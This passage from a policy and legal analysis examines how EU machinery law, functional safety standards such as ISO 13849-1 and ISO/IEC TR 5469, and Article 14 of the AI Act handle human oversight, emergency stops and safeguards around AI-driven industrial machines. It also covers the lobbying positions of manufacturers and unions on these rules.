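Manual release of a trapped person is hard to replace with automation. If the arm has pinned someone against the pallet, a colleague may need to release the brakes by hand and push the arm away. ISO 12100 lists means of freeing trapped people among the complementary measures too. A person's judgement adds something here that a light curtain can't, although the injury has already begun.

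### Mistakes and emergency stops

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires control systems to be built so that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Overlooking a warning is a highly foreseeable error. Suppose the AI plans a path across a worker's position, and the only protection is an on-screen message asking the worker to reject the path. One overlooked message creates a hazardous situation, so the design appears to breach the clause even if the worker catches 99 bad paths out of 100.

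The same section also requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. A bad path generated by a trained model is arguably such an error. Together, the two provisions mean that something has to keep the arm away from people when both the AI and the person watching it are wrong.

The duty has limits, as Section 1.1.2 allows for some remaining risk. Under the general principles of Annex III, a maker that cannot meet an objective with the current state of the art must come as close to it as possible. Associations of mobile-machinery makers relied on that principle at the European Commission's expert group in April 2025 when discussing contact with overhead power lines, a hazard for which some machines have no ready technical solution. A maker may therefore lawfully rely on a person's attention to control part of a risk, but only after showing that no available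 technical measure would control that part.

The law is more explicit about emergency stops, which section 1.2.4.3 describes as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The function must be available at all times, in every operating mode, but the maker of the robot cell can't use a red button beside the gate as a reason to leave out the light curtain. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives both the protective stop and the emergency stop as examples of safety functions. The light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically when somebody crosses it, whereas a person has to trigger an emergency stop.

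Hand-held and hand-guided portable machines need no emergency stop. Neither does any machine on which one would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures needed to deal with the danger. A large flywheel with no brake is a plausible example, since it would coast for just as long after an emergency stop as after an ordinary one. Every machine must still have an ordinary stop control. If a hand-guided machine contained high-risk AI, that control could probably provide the power to stop the system that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

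### How rarely a safety function may fail

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, but machine builders mostly use two narrower ones. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by *performance level* (PL), from a to e. IEC 62061 grades them by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 3 for machinery. In both systems, each level corresponds to a range for the hourly probability of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves people unprotected.

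| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case, at 4,000 operating hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one in 2.5 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 25 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | one in 83 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 250 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 2,500 years |

Under ISO 13849-1, the performance level (PL) a safety function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the hazard. If a robot could cause lasting injury and people are often near it, the function needs PL e, or PL d if they could realistically get out of the way. Human alertness therefore lowers the requirement by only one level, which allows roughly ten times the rate of dangerous failures. The 2011 robot standards, EN ISO 10218-1 and -2, made PL d the default for a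 robot's safety functions. The European standards bodies have since revised both, according to a European Commission decision.

AI fits badly into this scheme. Adler and Klaes report that models for common classification tasks misclassify between one case in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many state-of-the-practice measures. If people approach the robot four times an hour and the detector misses one approach in a thousand, it leaves somebody unprotected about once every 250 hours. The limit at PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the detector's failure rate is about 4,000 times too high. A human lookout who missed one approach in a thousand would exceed the limit by the same factor. Newer detectors may do better than these 2022 figures, but the gap is large.

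A detector looks at each person many times, but its misses are correlated from frame to frame. A worker crouching behind a pallet in a reflective jacket may be as hard to recognise in the tenth frame as in the first. The detector could therefore miss the worker ten times in a row, which would almost never happen if its misses were independent.

The comparison is also rougher than it looks from the numbers. As Adler and Klaes explain, the standards apply their failure probabilities only to random hardware faults, such as a relay that welds shut. They treat every software fault as *systematic*, meaning present from the start, and address it by prescribing development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. The standards do not measure how well those methods work, so nobody can simply write an equivalent list for machine learning and show that it is as effective.

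### Protection around the AI

Proving that an AI system is reliable enough is so hard that engineers prefer designs that stay safe when it fails. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. According to the report, an architecture that keeps its safety properties when something fails is preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone.

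TR 5469 sorts AI by its role in the machine. At usage level A1, it makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system, for example by detecting people on camera and stopping the robot. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. For example, a path planner that keeps driving the arm towards the edge of its zone makes the limiter act more often. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function at all, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour. Levels A2 and B cover diagnosis and development tools.

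The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. According to the report, no adequate methods for Class III were known when it was published. Deep-learning models usually belong in Class II or III.

The two scales give makers a practical reason to put independent protection around the AI. At levels A to C, the model may learn only during development, and there is no accepted route for Class III technology. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class, and the model may keep learning in service. If the cell's maker separates the path planner from the safety controller well enough, developers can make the planner as opaque and changeable as they like.

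Egawa and Mariani summarise three ways of building such protection.

When a monitor detects trouble, a *back-up* either hands control to a simple non-AI function or switches the machine off. The monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data, outputs outside a known boundary or unusual activity inside the network. The AI's own confidence is an unreliable warning sign, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor must also act early enough for the machine to reach a safe state, since a moving arm can't stop instantly.

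*Supervision.* A conventional function keeps the AI within safe limits, an arrangement that TR 5469 calls a *safety cage*. Fixed limits can be crude. If the only rule is a maximum speed, that speed has to be safe right next to the boundary, so the arm crawls everywhere else too. A better rule depends on position. If the arm reacts after 0.1 seconds and slows by 4 metres per second every second, its speed v at a distance s from the boundary must satisfy

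0.1v + v² / 8 ≤ s.

The arm may move at up to about 1.6 metres per second when it is half a metre from the boundary, and at up to just under 0.6 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. The AI can choose any movement that meets the rule.

With redundancy, several AI models do the same job and a voting system compares their outputs. Egawa and Mariani reserve this for cases in which the maker has neither a safe back-up nor known limits. It should come last because the models can fail for the same reason. If two models each miss one person in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But if a tenth of each model's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a reflective jacket, both will miss about one person in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity through separate teams, training data,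 labelling rules, sensors and hardware.

TR 5469 also considers a human supervisor who approves decisions or steps in at critical moments, perhaps with a simulation that shows the likely outcome of each choice. It warns that human supervision sometimes doesn't reduce risk enough and can introduce new risks. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice doesn't understand why the self-driving car is going so slowly, and takes over.

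A technical report contains only guidance. A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. DIN's project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, and for AI used to develop safety functions. BSI describes the series as a guide for developers of safety-related systems that contain AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, on examples of application, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. As of early December, ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part.

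### The German safety bodies and the unions

Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) brings together employers, workers, the federal and regional governments and the statutory accident insurers, so its joint position carries more weight than a statement from any one of them. In KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025), they agree that manufacturers must demonstrably ensure that an AI component's wrong decisions cannot make the system behave unsafely. If the overall risk during operation becomes too high, the system must switch to a safe state. The requirement covers both safety functions and "assistive product functions with a bearing on safety", so it could apply to the cell's path planner as well as a camera that detects people.

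KAN bases this position on the errors of AI, not on the inattention of workers. It calls for both error avoidance, which means making the model as good as possible, and error control, which it considers essential for safety functions. It wants AI risk management to follow the logic of EN ISO 12100 rather than ISO 31000, a standard on risks to organisations, because an organisation may accept a risk to gain something, while a worker exposed to a safety risk can only lose. KAN also wants makers to adapt established functional safety methods to AI, though it accepts that those methods cannot yet handle some AI processes.

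In May 2025, before the 2026 amendment, KAN wanted machinery committees to wait for the general AI standards and not write AI requirements of their own. That made sense then, but the position is weaker now because the general standards are late. At its April 2026 meeting, the European Commission said it would restrict the citation of older machinery standards where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A cell maker who fully follows an older standard will therefore still have to prove separately that the AI is safe.

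The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) agrees that protection is the designer's job, but it wants the AI Act to enforce that. In a statement on the provisional deal in May 2026, which the Estonian union confederation EAKL republished as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), the ETUC said that taking machinery out of the Act's direct scope "fragments the EU's safety architecture". It considered the change unnecessary because the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, concluded that worker protection becomes negotiable when industry lobbies hard enough.

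The ETUC had earlier opposed industry requests to delay independent assessment of AI in safety functions by at least two more years. In CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, it argued that governments can accredit notified bodies before harmonised standards exist. That is a sound answer to the complaint that assessment has to wait for standards, but without them a notified body still has to decide for itself how much testing of an AI detector is enough.

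Ståhl and Romani, both ETUC officials, illustrate the confederation's concern with a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Ståhl and Romani conclude that responsibility for new risks must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, and that workers should not discover a system's limits seconds before an accident. They also want effective human oversight to remain possible and failures to be traceable.

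Their story supports an override as much as better design, since the colleague is unhurt only because the driver had a working brake pedal. But it is a poor argument for relying on drivers, because this one was already at the controls, was looking the right way, and had time to stop. The unions' two demands are compatible as long as the maker treats the pedal as an extra safeguard. A maker who used the pedal to justify a weaker detector would pass the risk to the driver, which the ETUC objects to.

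### Hazards that nobody foresaw

The case for an override rests on hazards that the maker did not foresee, and safety engineers concede much of that point. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that engineers can hardly foresee and test every situation an autonomous machine will meet, so a safety function can work as specified and still be unsafe. Their example is a mobile robot in an open yard that makes the wrong evasive manoeuvres when it meets a type of moving object its designers never considered, such as a bicycle. TR 5469 describes the uncertainty of such environments as beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments.

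Still, the designer often doesn't need to foresee the cause. The robot cell's mechanical stops hold whether the AI swings the arm towards the walkway because of glare on the camera, a casting of an unfamiliar shape or a fault in its training data. A moving arm can injure someone in far fewer ways than a trained model can go wrong, so the designer can deal with those ways one by one. This works best for machines that stay in one place. In an open yard the designer can't fence everything off, and the protection itself has to recognise what is happening. Limits can also be too tight. TR 5469 notes that simple limits on the output can restrict an AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter, in which case there is little point in installing it.

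Some hazards get past every limit. Suppose the AI learns a faster way of stacking, and the new stacks stay upright in the cell but lean once the conveyor has carried them outside. The arm never exceeded its speed limit or left its zone, and the fence doesn't help because the danger is now outside the cell. A worker who sees one leaning can stop the line before the stack falls. This is the best case for an override. Nobody has to watch the robot all day for this to work, as long as whoever notices a problem can act on it.

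The designer still can't count on that person being there or reading the situation correctly. The driver on black ice also met a condition that nobody had explained, and made things worse by overriding the machine's precautions, which were justified. Adler and Klaes propose a more systematic way to find what the designers missed. The maker writes down the assumptions behind its safety argument and attaches *safety performance indicators* to them, which show whether each assumption holds after the machine is sold. For the stacking robot, one indicator could be the angle of each pallet load as it leaves the cell. If the loads begin to lean, the maker learns that an assumption was wrong and can add a tilt sensor that stops the conveyor automatically.

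## The manufacturers' case against continuous monitoring

Manufacturers' associations agree with safety engineers that a machine should protect people by its design. Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology industries, went further in 2022 and asked legislators to require human oversight only where a product's risk analysis shows that it is needed. That request comes close to an objection to *continuous monitoring*, in which a person watches the machine or its data throughout operation, ready to intervene. But Orgalim did not use the term, and the industry campaign that followed was mainly about certification, deadlines and overlapping laws.

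The associations' papers contain three claims that are easy to run together:

- Watching a driverless machine defeats the purpose of automating it. This is about human monitoring.
- Existing law and ordinary safeguards already deal with the risks of AI. This bears on monitoring indirectly, since a watcher adds less to a machine that is already safe.
- Complying with two sets of rules costs too much. This is about paperwork and outside assessment.

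### Existing law and the "safety envelope"

In early 2019 the European Commission was considering whether to revise the Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation. Orgalim (2019) asked it not to. Orgalim argued that industrial AI is "narrow", so a machine performs only the task that people gave it. Learning may help the machine find the best temperature for a gas turbine, but it cannot change the turbine's purpose. The manufacturer therefore knows the machine's limits when assessing the risks, and the directive's requirements apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Orgalim went through those requirements one by one to show how they apply to AI.

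A manufacturer can know a machine's task without knowing how it will move, though. A robot that only stacks castings can still swing its arm through the place where a worker is standing. Orgalim also describes learning inconsistently. It says in one place that manufacturers let a machine use new patterns during operation, and in another that the learning phase ends before the machine enters service.

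Orgalim's case in 2019 relied heavily on human control. It assured the Commission that "the human still maintains the ultimate control of the machine" and that users can always override changes an AI makes to the settings. It also said that AI machines work either in structured environments or in unstructured ones "under strict human supervision", and therefore called comparisons with driverless vehicles misleading. Orgalim thus did not object to overrides as such, and it offered supervision as one reason the old law was good enough.

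As evidence, Orgalim cited decades of AI use in manufacturing "without any negative impact on the safety of users", but it gave no accident figures. Eight months later, Orgalim's *Policy decoded* (2019) reported that the federation's experts saw no evidence that this record would change, and that the federation was still gathering real-world examples from companies. SEMI, which represents makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment, told the Commission that its members had used AI for years without health and safety risks, but it gave no data either. Much of the AI that SEMI described finds faults and improves yields, so even a record with no accidents would be weak evidence about the safety of AI that detects people.

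A record of that kind could be persuasive if somebody published it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the limit for performance level d, a manufacturer needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 750 machines running 4,000 hours each, which an industry with decades of experience may well have. Manufacturers would have to count failures as well as injuries, because accident statistics don't include cases where a detector misses somebody who then steps aside.

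The construction equipment makers' association, CECE, made the argument in more technical terms in May 2020, when it responded to proposals from governments and others for the new law. CECE maintained in *Revision of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2020) that machine learning "in itself does not create new risks", because it is a technology and not a function such as lifting people. Whatever the AI does, CECE said, the machine stays inside a "safety envelope" that the maker develops at the design stage, taking account of the surroundings and any workers nearby.

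This is the same idea as the safety cage that functional safety engineers recommend, and it is the best engineering argument in the manufacturers' papers. It holds when the AI plans the work and separate equipment enforces the limits, but not when the AI is part of the envelope, as in an excavator whose AI camera determines whether anyone is within reach of the bucket. France had raised this problem, pointing out that the usual tools for evaluating software do not work on AI that performs a safety function. CECE replied that the directive already covered such software as "logic units" and that it must meet the requirements for safety-related software. This reply settles the camera's legal category but does not provide a method for testing it.

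CECE also opposed a Dutch proposal that learning machines should indicate what they are about to do and on what information. It offered the safety envelope in response to other Dutch proposals, under which learning must not take a machine outside its defined task and movement space, and a machine that has made a wrong decision must be correctable so that the error does not recur. The 2023 Machinery Regulation has close counterparts to all of these proposals. If its correction clause derives from the Dutch text, that is a reason to read the clause mainly as requiring that the machine's behaviour can be repaired afterwards, and less as requiring somebody to stay at the controls.

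Manufacturers did not all agree. A robotics association wanted the law to replace "driver" with "supervisor" for autonomous machines, and to exempt remote supervisory stations from the emergency stop. It argued that a remote supervisor may have only partial information and be unable to judge the hazard, in which case a stop could create new dangers. CECE rejected both ideas, answering that an emergency stop must not introduce new hazards and that designers already take the machine's operation into account. CECE restated the requirement but did not explain how a supervisor with partial information would know when to press the button. The robotics association accepted that a person remains responsible for the safety of autonomous work, and did not argue for unsupervised machines.

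### Driverless machines and Article 14

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Orgalim published its suggested amendments on 9 March 2022. Orgalim (2022) called Article 14 "problematic in the context of industrial or agricultural use", because the main use of AI there "concerns driverless machines". It warned that the article would constrain the technology and create barriers to innovation, and said the obligations should be proportionate to the risk.

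Orgalim gives no further argument on this point. What it says can fairly be read as a claim that watching defeats the purpose of automation, but it doesn't explain why. Presumably its concern was the draft's requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively "during the period in which the AI system is in use". If that means someone must watch a driverless tractor for as long as it works, the farmer has only replaced the driver with a person who watches.

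Orgalim did not provide the numbers needed to judge how much that would matter. A farm with four tractors saves no labour if each needs its own watcher, but saves three-quarters if one person can oversee all four. Even with one watcher per machine, there would still be some benefits. Orgalim itself pointed out that AI safety components can improve safety by taking the operator out of the danger zone, and this would also be true of a watcher in a farm office.

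Orgalim also gave no evidence for its statement about the main use of AI. The same paper's introduction lists self-driving machinery alongside predictive maintenance, energy efficiency and adapting production to demand, without ranking them. Orgalim's 2019 list of industrial uses mostly covered quality, breakdowns and routine production work, with warehouse transport as one item among many. Driverless machines may have been the main use among systems likely to count as high-risk, which would make the objection more reasonable, but Orgalim did not make that distinction.

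Orgalim proposed amending the first paragraph of Article 14 so that manufacturers would have to design for human oversight only "where required by the risk analysis" under the relevant product law. It left the comments column in its table of amendments blank for this change.

The proposal has merit because machinery designers choose guards and sensors by assessing the risk, and it is odd to prescribe one measure in advance for every machine. If a driverless mower works in a locked solar park and stops whenever the gate opens, its maker could reasonably conclude that nobody needs to watch it. After assessing the risk of using the same mower in a public park, the maker might decide that it needs a supervisor.

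The condition would remove oversight where it is most useful, since legislators wanted oversight largely for hazards that the risk analysis misses. The amendment also went beyond the complaint, because paragraph 1 governs a machine's design, not its staffing. The mower's maker could have omitted both the display showing what the AI is doing and the person watching it, although machinery law would still have required a way to stop the machine.

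Two more of Orgalim's amendments would have removed many machines from the high-risk class, so Article 14 would no longer have applied to them. One limited the class to AI that is a machine's *only* safety component and whose behaviour evolves. Most machines also have a guard or another conventional safeguard, so few would have qualified. The other amendment exempted AI that only makes recommendations, arguing that it is "the duty of the human intervention" to refuse any that could create a risk.

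The second exemption fits poorly with the rest of the manufacturers' case. If an AI advises a crane operator that a lift is safe and the operator believes it, the only protection left is the operator's judgement, which is the last resort under the principles of safety integration. Orgalim thus treated human judgement as enough when the AI advises, but objected to a general requirement for human oversight when the AI acts by itself.

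### The request to postpone the AI clauses

Machine makers were more troubled by third-party certification than by human oversight. When the Commission's original proposals appeared, Patrick Schwarzkopf, then head of robotics and automation at the German engineering association VDMA, objected that "extensive mandatory third-party certification requirements" would discourage the use of AI (*Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry*, Robotics and Automation News). That objection does not rule out accepting a person at the controls.

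The same concern prompted four associations to make a joint request to the Commission in September 2025. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* names them as CECE, CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden machinery) and FEM (materials handling). In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), they asked to delay the two Machinery Regulation entries that require a notified body to assess self-evolving safety AI. They wanted the delay to last at least 24 months from the day the Commission's guide settled what those entries mean.

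The manufacturers wanted a delay because they were uncertain whether their software would need outside assessment. They said functional safety belongs to the "deeper layers" of a machine's architecture, so a maker who misjudges this may choose the wrong architecture and have to redesign it. The complaint was justified, because the Commission's officials and the farm machinery makers had disagreed that April about the meaning of "self-evolving". But the proposed delay had no fixed end. The guide was still unfinished on AI safety functions in November 2026, so the delay would probably have lasted until late 2028 at the earliest.

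The request does not mention human oversight. In the Regulation's section on control systems, it objects only to the data log, not to the clause requiring that a learning machine always be correctable.

CECIMO's *Simplification Priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025), published a month later, contains no complaint about oversight either, but it describes a problem that affects oversight. A company that builds another firm's AI module into a computer-controlled machine tool and sells the machine under its own name becomes the legal "provider" of the AI, perhaps without knowing how the developer trained it. CECIMO worried about responsibility for risk management and data. The company would also struggle to tell a machinist when the module is likely to be wrong, and a machinist who doesn't know this will find it hard to use an override well. CECIMO wanted the law to distinguish developers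 from integrators and to leave monitoring, incident reports and updates with the original developer.

According to IBF Solutions, the ETUC opposed the postponement and argued in November 2025 that a delay would itself create uncertainty and lead to more non-compliant machines. By January 2026 the associations had dropped the AI part. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), in a version dated 19 January on the farm machinery makers' website, concerns only cybersecurity. The signatories gave no reason, but IBF Solutions suggests they may have wanted to improve their chances on the rest.

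The revised *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) contains the most detailed cost estimate in the campaign. It estimates that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years and €130,000 for training, standards work and analysis. None of these costs relate to AI, so the estimate cannot support a claim about the cost of human oversight.

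### The demand for Section B

By then the industry mainly wanted to move machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. ZVEI (2025), the German electrical industry association, had complained that the two laws defined a safety component differently. In February 2026 the Federation of German Industries, BDI (2026), added that notified bodies were already working at capacity and that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, each taking at least a year to put into practice. BDI wanted the high-risk requirements delayed by 24 months.

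BDI wanted the requirements built into product law rather than dropped, on condition that product law added nothing beyond the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry association, took the same position that month in its paper *AI omnibus* (2026) and argued that the move would let regulators adapt the obligations to each sector. This is an advantage for human oversight, because the AI Act's general wording is the same for a driverless tractor as for software that sorts job applications.

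VDMA was more demanding. In a short paper on the draft compromise, it insisted on Section B and opposed adding wording about changes to the essential health and safety requirements, pointing legislators to the Machinery Regulation instead. It would rather keep the original AI Act than accept a "halfway solution" that might cause more confusion. VDMA's *AI Act* (2024), an entry in the German lobby register, shows that the association sent the paper to the federal labour and economy ministries on 22 April 2026.

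VDMA also proposed a fallback in case machinery stayed in Section A, under which more specific product law would take precedence over the AI Act wherever it covered the risks that Articles 9 to 15 address. Those articles include the oversight requirement in Article 14, so a manufacturer could have argued that machinery law's rules on stopping and control modes displaced it. But VDMA never mentioned oversight or monitoring, and its stated objection was to duplication. During the negotiations its deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, called for an end to "double regulation" and said that legislators could simplify the rules without creating loopholes, because machine safety, including AI, is already strictly regulated.

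According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), individual companies also lobbied for the change, including Siemens and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. A wiki is weak evidence, and the page attributes no view on human monitoring to either company.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Manufacturers got the structure they wanted, but not the lighter content some had hoped for.

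| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Oversight only where the risk analysis requires it (Orgalim) | Article 14 covers all high-risk AI, in proportion to risk, autonomy and context, and the delegated act must reflect it |
| Notified-body checks on self-evolving safety AI at least 24 months after the guide settles the terms (joint request) | Checks start on 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk requirements 24 months later (CECIMO, BDI) | 12 months later for AI in products, on 2 August 2028 |
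| Machinery in Section B (VDMA, BDI, DIGITALEUROPE) | Adopted |
| No added wording on health and safety requirements (VDMA) | The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |
| No product rules that go beyond the AI Act (BDI, DIGITALEUROPE) | Protection must be "consistent with" the AI Act |

DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry association, celebrated the deal. Its statement that day, *AI omnibus* (2026), put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure, a maximum rather than an average, came from a 2025 report on AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel. The statement did not explain how much of it came from duplicated assessment, documentation or anything else. The move can spare the firm a second assessment, but it would save money on oversight itself only if the delegated act requires less than Article 14 does.

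In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), the German digital association Bitkom welcomed the end of double testing and documentation but thought the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary.

Legislators shared the concern about overlap and also cited the "specific nature" of machinery as a reason for the move, in a recital that EUROGIP quotes. Orgalim's objection about driverless machines is still open, and the delegated act gives manufacturers another chance to raise it. They could ask the Commission to specify when one person may oversee several machines, or when a machine may run with nobody watching. Their case would be stronger than in 2022 if they included figures on how often their machines need help, how quickly they need it, and what happens when nobody gives it.

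## Does the law require someone to watch all the time?

Orgalim complains that Article 14 of the AI Act is a poor fit for driverless machines. That complaint is much stronger if the article requires a person to watch the machines all the time than if it requires only that a person be able to watch and step in.

### Two readings of Article 14

On a strict reading, somebody has to watch the machine the whole time it is in use. Paragraph 1, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". For a machine that runs from ten at night until six in the morning, that period is all eight hours. Paragraph 4(a) adds that overseers must be able to "duly monitor" a system's operation, partly so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, and a person who isn't looking may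 miss one.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the strict reading some support. It describes Article 14 as functional and not very prescriptive, but argues that paragraph 4 rests on the naive assumption that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, but overseers of a fleet of driverless vehicles face the same difficulty.

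The flexible reading starts with paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The list in paragraph 4, which includes monitoring, applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under this reading, a maker could plan for some machines to be watched constantly and others to be checked occasionally.

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, generally wants a person to approve each action of a high-risk system, but it insists only that a person be present at some point in the process. Where people can exercise less oversight, it wants stricter checks and governance. Even in its example of an insulin pump, where a doctor approves each dose, staff also respond to alerts from the pump or the patient.

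### Why the wording favours flexibility

The phrases behind the strict reading describe an ability. Paragraph 1 concerns systems that people "can" oversee, and paragraph 4 concerns people who are "enabled" to "be able to" monitor. The words "in use" specify when that ability must exist. A car's brakes must work for the whole journey, but the driver doesn't keep a foot on the pedal. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the article doesn't require a human to be present, only that a human be able to override. Bauer runs a compliance firm and was writing about the economics of liability, so this isn't legal authority, but it fits the text.

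Legislators also explicitly required human involvement where they wanted it, as in paragraph 5 for biometric matches, but they set no comparable requirement for machines. California, by contrast, explicitly required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment.

The strict reading doesn't follow from the word "monitor" either. A nurse monitors a patient by taking readings at intervals and responding to alarms. "Duly" most naturally means properly, or as well as the situation requires, which concerns quality more than duration. It would also be odd for a law to require constant watching without limiting how long one person may do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives maximum durations for oversight tasks as an example of the detail a compliance checklist would have to add to Article 14.

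The Act's treatment of autonomy also suggests that no one has to watch all the time. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the Act's definition of an AI system as covering everything from software that needs confirmation for each action to software that needs none. The Act regulates high-risk systems at the autonomous end of that range rather than banning them, and paragraph 3 makes the level of autonomy one of the factors that determine the oversight. A more autonomous machine could therefore need more oversight, but that oversight could take forms other than a permanent watcher.

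*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the concept of oversight. It argues that a system can make its ordinary decisions without the overseer, who can still intervene when needed. It calls this being "on the loop". AESIA uses the phrase more narrowly, for review after the event only. A person who approves every output without really examining it is in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight.

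The flexible reading is therefore the better one, but the oversight still has to be effective. If nobody is watching when an anomaly occurs, another system has to detect it and alert a person in time to act. A maker who relies on alarms has to show that they cover the dangerous anomalies. Continuous watching may well be a proportionate measure if a person could recognise a danger that sensors cannot, and would have time to respond. The maker can reach that conclusion in the risk assessment for one machine without it becoming the rule for all machines.

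There is no agreed way to measure whether oversight is effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that nobody has an objective benchmark for "safe enough", and that the result depends on the technology, the person and the setting. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a chapter in which the legal scholar Melanie Fink relates effectiveness to the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment. Hours spent watching is not one of these factors, so a supervisor who watched a screen all night without permission to stop the line would still lack the necessary authority.

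The strict reading has one practical advantage, which is that an inspector can see whether someone is sitting at a desk. It is much harder to check whether that person could override the machine. Bauer observes that regulators can see procedure, such as who was given the job and the training, but that procedure is a poor proxy for ability. A flexible rule therefore needs better evidence than a staffing rota, such as tests in which the supervisor must respond to a simulated fault.

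There is no official guidance yet on which reading is correct. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and later guidelines are to explain how to comply.

### Supervision of autonomous mobile machines

The rules for mobile machines in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation address the question more directly. They define *autonomous mobile machinery* as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". These rules apply whether or not the machine's AI is high-risk. They cover warehouse vehicles and driverless mowers, but most farm tractors fall outside the Regulation because they have their own EU approval law.

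The Regulation defines the *supervisory function* as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for this. Someone who steers a machine by remote control is a *driver*, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if, for instance, the driver loses control or a validation signal doesn't arrive in time.

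A supervisor may only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and when the protective devices are working. While the function is active, the machine must supply enough information for a complete and accurate view of what it is doing. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.

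The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both. So if a supervisor orders a vehicle to start while someone is kneeling in front of it, the vehicle must not move.

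Section 3.2.4 ends with the condition that the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. This condition applies to the function, and the definition already says that the surveillance is not permanent. The supervisor's display must therefore be live whenever the machine runs, but the supervisor may look away from it.

The same chapter requires constant human control of some machines, but legislators wrote no such rule for autonomous ones. A self-propelled machine with a ride-on driver may travel only if the driver is at the controls, and a machine that someone walks behind may move only while that person keeps operating the control.

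The Regulation doesn't define "active", which could mean that the equipment is powered and connected, or that a supervisor is also logged in and reachable. The second meaning makes more sense, because nobody can supervise a machine through alerts that nobody receives, but the text doesn't clearly require it. The section also begins with "where relevant", so a manufacturer might argue that some machines need no supervisory function. That argument is most plausible for a machine in a fully enclosed zone where a stop never leaves anyone in danger.

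### One supervisor and ten vehicles

Suppose ten driverless vehicles move pallets through a warehouse during an eight-hour night shift. Each uses AI to detect people and brakes automatically. One supervisor sits in an office with a map, camera views and an alert list. If the law required undivided attention for each vehicle, the shift would need ten supervisors. One person dividing the shift equally among the vehicles could watch each for only 48 minutes.

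Most events don't involve the supervisor. When a cleaner steps into an aisle, the nearest vehicle brakes, waits and drives on. Later, a fallen box blocks another vehicle, which stops and sends an alert. The supervisor checks the camera and orders it into an empty bay. The supervisory function doesn't allow them to steer it around the box with a joystick, since that would be driving, or to give it a different route or a higher speed.

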